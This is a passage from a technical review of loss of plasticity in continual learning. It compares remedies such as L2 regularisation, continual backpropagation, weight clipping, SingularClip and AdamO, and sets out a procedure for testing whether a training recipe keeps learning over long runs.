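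After each cycle, the team copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which never appeared in the main sequence. They regularly measured the copy's loss on Vietnamese text it had not seen and calculated the area under the loss curve. A larger area meant slower or less effective learning. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

Models of every size eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models, with 5 million and 12 million weights, but only after the seventh for the model with 83 million. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before it declined. Larger models began to decline later, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before its decline began.

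Out-of-date averages in Adam are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the models with AdamW, resetting its state and gradually raising the learning rate at the start of each task. Its decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 also prevent Adam's very long steps. The models had layer normalisation and a weight decay of 0.1, so this combination does not fully prevent loss of plasticity. The researchers did not compare optimisers or remove normalisation, so the optimiser or normalisation could still have sped up or slowed the decline.

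The models also lost plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training, which limits how much making task changes more gradual can help.

These results compare each model with itself after one cycle, and a model that has declined may still learn faster than a fresh one. *FIRE* (2026), which introduces a method for partly reinitialising a network, found that longer pretraining (the first, general stage of a language model's training) reduced the base model's advantage over one whose weights had been completely reset. The reset model still could not outperform it. A reset discards a great deal of useful knowledge from a language model, but little from a network trained on unrelated pixel orders.

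### Why a few rounds of fine-tuning are a weak test

Developers often fine-tune a language model a few times, for example on instructions and then on specialist text, which may not change the model enough for a slow decline to become visible. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that an earlier study of models with more than a billion weights had only eight tasks. On permuted MNIST, online normalisation appeared useful for many more than eight tasks before it did harm.

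The amount of training differs too. Suppose a fine-tuning stage has 3,000 updates with a step size of 0.00001. If the steps point in random directions, a typical weight moves by about 0.0005. In the language experiment, one task had 9,537 updates, and the largest model's learning rate was 0.001. If we ignore weight decay, the same calculation shows a typical weight moving by about 0.1 during that task, or about 180 times as far. The model was then trained on hundreds more tasks.

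Differences between optimisers can therefore be missed after a single round of fine-tuning. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) reports that Adam and SGD performed similarly after fine-tuning vision transformers, with Adam's learning rate set to a hundredth of SGD's. The comparison is direct but covers only one stage of training. The paper also uses "plasticity" to mean how strongly a component's outputs respond to its inputs, rather than a network's ability to keep learning.

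Long pretraining can harm even the first fine-tuning stage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that extra pretraining on general web text can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning than one pretrained on fewer tokens. This fits the decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found when the mixture of languages stayed fixed. One very long task may therefore also reduce plasticity, so the number of tasks is not enough to judge the risk.

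Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. Some of these models did worse than others at the end of pretraining but better after fine-tuning, so pretraining loss can be a misleading guide to which settings are best for later learning. Stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting and constrained the attention matrices, so its benefit need not come only from smaller weights. The study compared models trained with different settings, rather than following one model through a long series of tasks.

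None of these language-model studies isolates the effect of Adam, normalisation or dropout on plasticity. None of them follows a language model through long reinforcement learning with PPO, where the policy collapse seen in simulated robots would be most relevant.

### Why there are so few comparisons of optimisers

Researchers usually keep the optimiser fixed to isolate another part of training. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, the study that used Adam as a stress test, kept the optimiser, the network and the amount of training the same in its case studies. That design is a sensible way to compare activation functions, but it cannot show whether their ranking depends on Adam.

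In one of those comparisons, networks learned the classes of CIFAR-100 either all together or in successive groups. Across activation functions, average accuracy ranged from 59% to 74% when networks learned the classes together and from 21% to 33% when they learned them in groups. A version of ReLU that lets a random share of negative inputs through did best in both settings. If Adam's long steps are partly responsible for killing ReLU units, some of this version's advantage when learning in groups might disappear with SGD. Accuracy in that setting also depends on forgetting, so repeating the comparison with SGD would not settle the question by itself.

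The table shows how little the main studies of gradual change and larger networks reveal about the three standard tools.

| Study | Optimisers | Normalisation | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Mou | Adam | layer or batch | abrupt and smooth changes |
| *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* | ordinary training and AdamO | none or layer | ways of training a small transformer |
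| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Adam variants, Shampoo, Apollo and Kron | layer in PQN and SimBa | optimisers, skip connections and network size |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | AdamW | layer | model size |

Comparing Adam with SGD in a language model is also difficult because SGD often trains transformers poorly even on a fixed dataset. Researchers would need to measure how quickly models trained with each optimiser fell behind fresh models trained with the same one. Comparing decay rates within AdamW would be easier and would test the suspected mechanism more directly.

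## What should change in a standard recipe when training will continue?

Most of a standard recipe can probably stay if something limits the growth of the weights and the recipe has kept working over a very long run. Researchers still disagree about whether a network also needs a steady supply of fresh random units. Some think it does, and would replace tools designed for training once with methods made for continual learning. Others would keep Adam and normalisation, but change their settings and control the size of the weights.

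### The case for new tools and the case for new settings

Dohare and colleagues conclude that "sustained deep learning requires a random, non-gradient component". In their view, gradient descent uses up the variety that random starting weights give a network's units and cannot restore it, so the training method must keep adding more.

Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, give this view some theoretical support. They analyse a single ReLU unit whose target is chosen by an adversary who knows the unit's starting weights. Gradient descent can then get stuck in a poor solution, so that its average excess loss over the best possible solution never shrinks to zero, even with L2 regularisation. With an idealised procedure that resets the unit whenever necessary, the average excess loss after T steps falls roughly as (ln T)/T. Practical training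 differs from this setting because a large network has many other units that can take over from a stuck one, and real tasks are not chosen by an adversary.

The opposing view is that particular settings cause the damage. Setting Adam's two decay rates equal removes its longest steps, and rescaling the weights can keep a normalised network learning well. In Dohare and colleagues' own experiment on Continual ImageNet, L2 regularisation kept accuracy improving over 5,000 tasks with no random component, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that randomness is necessary. But the simulated ant still declined with tuned Adam, and so did language models with safe decay rates, layer normalisation and weight decay.

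The two views overlap because continual backpropagation runs on top of an ordinary optimiser. It worked with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100 and with tuned Adam on the simulated ant task. So under either view, a developer can start from a standard recipe and decide what to add.

### Pulling all the weights back

With SGD, L2 regularisation of strength λ shrinks the weights as part of each update:

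θₜ = (1 − αλ)·θₜ₋₁ − α·gₜ

This matters most in a normalised network, where nothing else stops the weights from growing. Suppose that Adam moves each weight by α per update, at right angles to the current weights, and that a separate step shrinks the weights by a share αλ, as in AdamW. If w is the typical weight, w² grows by α² per update and shrinks by about 2αλw². The two balance when

w = √(α / 2λ)

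With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight settles near 0.07, and each step stays at about 1.4% of that size. Without decay, a similar calculation put each step at 0.014% of the typical weight after 48 million updates. A very weak λ of 0.00001 would hardly help, because the typical weight would still reach about 5.6 in that time.

The main drawback of L2 regularisation is that its strength must be tuned. On Online Permuted MNIST, strengths outside a small range made the loss of plasticity worse. Even a strength that prevents decline can limit performance, as it did for the ant, whose policy was mediocre.

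Shrink and perturb adds random noise after the shrinking:

θₜ = (1 − s)·(weights after the gradient step) + noise

Shrink and perturb almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on Online Permuted MNIST but only reduced it on CIFAR-100. The amount of noise it adds to the weights is another setting to tune, because Dohare and colleagues found that too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, while too little had no effect. The noise also disturbs every weight, including those the network is relying on.

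### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation confines the randomness to units that contribute little. It keeps a running utility score uᵢ for each hidden unit:

uᵢ ← 0.99·uᵢ + 0.01·|hᵢ|·Σₖ|wᵢₖ|

Here hᵢ is the unit's output and the wᵢₖ are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 contributes 2 × 1.0 = 2, while a dead unit contributes nothing. After each ordinary update, the method does the following in every layer:

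1. Update each unit's utility and age.
2. Multiply the number of units older than a set age by the replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, choose the least useful of these older units.
4. Give that unit new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb the network's output. Its utility also starts at zero, so the age limit protects it from replacement while it learns something useful. With 2,000 units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in a million, the method replaces one unit every 500 updates, or 96,000 per layer over the 48 million updates of Online Permuted MNIST.

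A wide range of replacement rates worked on that problem. On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation reached only slightly higher final accuracy than a fully reset network, but it learned much faster. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, compared with about 125 for the reset network.

The utility score is a heuristic that measures only a unit's effect on the next layer, and only on current data, so the method may discard a unit that an earlier task needed. Klein and colleagues add that tracking several quantities for every unit at every update takes considerable computation and memory. The ant experiments showed that the method was also much harder to tune in reinforcement learning.

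Farias and Jozefiak try to make replacement easier to tune with Self-Normalized Resets (SNR), which resets a unit when it has been silent for unusually long compared with its usual activity. Suppose SNR resets a unit after a silence that would normally have a one-in-a-million chance. A unit that normally responds to half of all examples would be reset after 20 silent examples, but one that normally responds to 1% would be reset after about 1,375. Using the same limit on silent examples for both would either reset the rarely active unit too soon or leave the other one dead for too long.

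"Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning" reports that SNR outperformed competing methods on four continual learning problems, with fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and that its one setting needed little tuning. The paper also introduces a language problem based on Shakespeare's text, with similar results. This is the best recent evidence for resetting units, though it comes from the method's developers.

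### Limiting the weights directly

Weight clipping, from *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, puts a hard limit on each weight. If a layer's weights start at random between −s and s, every update ends with

w ← clip(w, −κs, κs)

For a layer with 784 inputs, s is typically 1/√784, or about 0.036, so κ = 2 keeps every weight within ±0.071. Weights can move freely inside that range, whereas L2 regularisation keeps pulling useful weights towards zero even when they are small.

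The researchers tested this difference with streams of a million images whose labels changed every 2,500 images. A network can keep its features through such changes and relearn only how they match the labels. Several methods kept accuracy stable, but only weight clipping let it keep improving, with both SGD and Adam. In a separate warm-start test on CIFAR-10, clipping the weights once, after training on half the data, was enough to match the accuracy of a network trained on all the data from the start.

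Weight clipping adds only one setting, κ, but its limit assumes that the weights are initialised from a uniform distribution. If κ is too small, the network may be unable to represent a good solution, and the paper leaves this effect to future work. Clipping also allows very uneven singular values. If all the weights between 784 inputs and 300 units were 0.071, the weight matrix would have one singular value of about 35 and the rest would be zero.

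SingularClip, published in August 2026, limits the singular values themselves. Every K updates, it decomposes each weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and replaces it with

W ← U·clip(Σ, 1/c, c)·Vᵀ

Kastner and colleagues prove that clipping the singular values at both ends is the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of squared changes, that brings them all into the range. It therefore keeps more of what the network has learned than a reset does. Clipping only the large values also helped, but less. Clipping only the small ones did little better than no clipping, because the weights could still grow.

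They also tested SingularClip in BRO, a strong agent for robot control that normally relies on periodic resets. Replacing every reset with SingularClip improved performance for about the first 800,000 steps, after which the two versions performed equally well.

The decomposition takes about 51 milliseconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which is negligible if it happens rarely. The choice of c matters more, because a small c disturbs the network more and a large one may not prevent the loss of plasticity. In the robot tests with one update per time step, where SingularClip did worse than layer normalisation alone, performance kept rising with c, so the best setting was close to no clipping.

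The image tests were also easier than continual training usually is. Kastner and colleagues set K to the length of a task, so clipping coincided with task changes, which many continual learners cannot detect. Their version of permuted MNIST had 100 tasks of 200 updates each, or 20,000 in all, compared with 48 million in the original experiment.

AdamO, introduced in June 2026 in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, pushes all the singular values towards 1 a little at every update. For each weight matrix, it uses the penalty

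R = ‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σ(σᵢ² − 1)²

where I is the identity matrix and the σᵢ are the singular values. (If the layer has more inputs than outputs, WWᵀ replaces WᵀW.) The full update is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − αλ·∇R

The penalty's gradient stays out of Adam's two averages. Otherwise, Adam would divide that gradient by √v, and the penalty's strength would vary from weight to weight and over time.

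The table compares how these methods treat a matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.01, ignoring the task gradient. SpectralNorm, another common method, divides the matrix by its largest singular value.

| Method | New singular values | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| L2, shrinking by 10% | 3.6, 0.9, 0.009 | 400 |
| SpectralNorm | 1, 0.25, 0.0025 | 400 |
| SingularClip, c = 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 |
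| AdamO, one step with 4αλ = 0.01 | 3.4, 1, 0.0101 | 337 |

L2 regularisation and SpectralNorm shrink the matrix without making its singular values more even. AdamO quickly reduces the large singular value but takes about 400 steps to raise the smallest from 0.01 to 0.5, because its push on a small singular value is proportional to that value.

AdamO preserved plasticity over 1,000 tasks with permuted pixels, 200 with random labels and 1,000 with shuffled labels. It outperformed competing methods on all three, though only narrowly on the last. In reinforcement learning, PPO with AdamO performed consistently over 20 cycles (1.2 billion steps) of training on four small Atari-like games, while standard PPO gradually lost its ability to learn. AdamO needed a few per cent more time and about 4–5% more memory than Adam, and the strength of its penalty needs tuning.

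Weight clipping and AdamO both preserved plasticity with Adam still in place and without adding random units, which is a reason to keep the standard tools. However, the main comparisons for weight clipping, SingularClip and AdamO all leave out continual backpropagation, so they do not show that controlling the weights works better than replacing units.

### What broader comparisons found

Most of these results come from the developers of the winning method. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared many existing remedies using PPO. On-policy means that the agent learns only from data its current policy has collected. In their main task, an agent moved through a small maze, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. Each run had ten rounds, and the mazes changed between rounds in one of three ways:

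- **Permute:** the parts of the agent's observation were rearranged.
- **Window:** 100 new mazes replaced the old ones.
- **Expand:** 100 new mazes joined the old ones.

They compared each remedy with an agent that simply kept training and with one whose weights were all reset every round.

| Remedy | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|
| Resetting only the last layer | failed with all three changes |
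| Plasticity injection | worse than no remedy with all three |
| CReLU | failed with permute, worked with the other two |
| ReDo | helped somewhat, but worse than no remedy with expand |
| Layer normalisation | fixed performance in training mazes, but not reliably in unseen ones |
| L2 regularisation | helped with all three |
| Shrink and perturb | helped with all three |
| Regenerative regularisation | helped with all three |

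Plasticity injection freezes the last layer and adds a new trainable one, arranged so that the network's output does not change at first. Regenerative regularisation resembles L2 regularisation but pulls the weights towards their starting values θ₀ instead of zero:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α·gₜ − αλ·(θₜ₋₁ − θ₀)

Layer normalisation worked on both training and unseen mazes when combined with regenerative regularisation or with a soft version of shrink and perturb, which makes a tiny change after every update. The most successful methods in the mazes also worked in CoinRun. Both regenerative regularisation and soft shrink and perturb raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where new rooms appear as the agent explores. Juliani and Ash lacked the computing power to test the other remedies in that game.

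CReLU failed with these PPO agents, although it had preserved plasticity in agents that learned action values from stored experience as they switched between Atari games. A remedy that works with one kind of agent may therefore fail with another.

The successful methods all keep the weights close to their starting distribution, which at first seems to support adding fresh randomness. But soft shrink and perturb added very little in this study. Its update was

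θ ← (1 − b)·θ + b·(new random weights)

with b = 10⁻⁶ in the mazes. The random parts largely cancel out, and their combined spread never exceeds √(b/2), or about 0.07%, of the spread of the starting weights. The shrinking, in contrast, would halve a weight in about 693,000 updates if nothing else moved it. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from smaller weights. L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, also helped with all three changes.

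Juliani and Ash's statistical analysis is consistent with this. When they considered five measurements together, larger weights predicted worse performance in training mazes, but the number of dead units no longer did. In unseen mazes, only the number of dead units still predicted performance. The analysis had just 27 data points and cannot establish causes. The study also covered only ten rounds, so it provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of changes.

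Klein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much wider range of work. In a survey revised in April 2026, they review about 50 remedies for plasticity loss in reinforcement learning and find that general regularisation methods often do better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. Of the six successful combinations they examine, four include layer normalisation, three include complete resets of some layers and two include L2 regularisation.

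One recommendation is that developers start with two standard tools, layer normalisation and SpectralNorm. If these are not enough, developers can try soft resets such as shrink and perturb, which add fresh randomness.

The ranking is less certain than one from a single large experiment, because the studies in the survey used different tasks and measures. Klein and colleagues say that nobody can yet predict which remedy will suit a new problem. For example, layer normalisation greatly improved an agent controlling a simulated dog but worsened performance on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

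In Kastner and colleagues' comparison, networks that were completely reset for each task did worst on problems too hard to learn within one task. When tasks have enough in common for old knowledge to help, it makes sense to try limiting the weights first and replace units only if the network still falls behind.

### How to test an inherited recipe

No remedy works everywhere, so a developer who starts with a recipe designed for training a model once needs to test it on the kind of data they intend to use. The following procedure should catch the problems seen in the experiments so far.

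1. **Run far past the usual stopping point.** The test should have at least as many updates and task changes as the network will face in use. Standard PPO and online normalisation both looked successful in shorter runs. If a full-length test is too expensive, a smaller network can give an early warning, because small networks usually decline sooner.

2. **Compare with a fresh network on the same task.** At regular intervals, train a copy of the continuing network and a newly initialised one on the same new task, with the same optimiser and number of updates. Using a copy keeps the test from affecting the main run. Record how quickly each learns as well as where it finishes.

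3. **Choose settings by late performance as well as the average.** Many studies choose the setting with the best average over the whole run. That can favour a setting that starts very well and is still getting worse at the end.

4. **Change one ingredient at a time.** Test Adam's decay rates, normalisation, dropout and weight control separately, then try the combinations that look promising. Retune the step size after each change, since normalisation and weight control both alter the effective learning rate. Repeat each run with several random seeds.

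5. **Log weight size, dead units, effective rank and the largest update.** Record the first three at the start of each task. For the last, record the largest change in the weights over each fixed stretch of training, because an average would hide rare jumps.

The table uses invented accuracies to illustrate why the first three steps matter. The averages assume that accuracy changes in a straight line between the tasks shown. The last column gives the accuracy of a fresh network trained on task 500 with the same recipe.

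| Invented recipe | Task 10 | Task 100 | Task 250 | Task 500 | Average | Fresh network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard Adam and normalisation | 95% | 94% | 85% | 60% | 82.0% | 94% |
| B: A with equal decay rates | 93% | 93% | 91% | 82% | 89.5% | 92% |
| C: B with weight control | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88.0% | 87% |

Recipe A is the best after 10 tasks and the worst after 500. B has the highest average but is still declining, so C is the safest choice for a longer run. A fresh network trained with recipe A reaches 94% on task 500, more than any of the continuing networks. If the developer knows when tasks change, has the resources to retrain and does not need old knowledge, starting again with recipe A on each task would be better than continuing with any of the three.

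In reinforcement learning, a fresh agent also has to collect its own data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Klein and colleagues suggest plasticity injection as a diagnostic. If an agent improves soon after receiving a new trainable layer, lost plasticity was probably holding it back. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out plasticity loss, because the damage may be in earlier layers.

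The logs can help identify what to change next. Large jumps in the weights just after a task change are a sign that Adam's decay rates may need adjusting. Steadily growing weights in a normalised network are a sign that the effective learning rate is falling, which weight decay or Normalize-and-Project can limit. If dead units increase or effective rank falls while the weights stay small, replacing units is worth trying.

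Klein and colleagues would log the size of the weights and gradients in each layer, and the sharpest curvature of the loss. They leave out inactive units and feature rank because they regard both as later symptoms of problems that the other measurements can detect. Recording inactive units and the effective rank of the features still takes little compute, but these measurements should not be used to choose between recipes, since neither explained the harm from dropout on Online Permuted MNIST.
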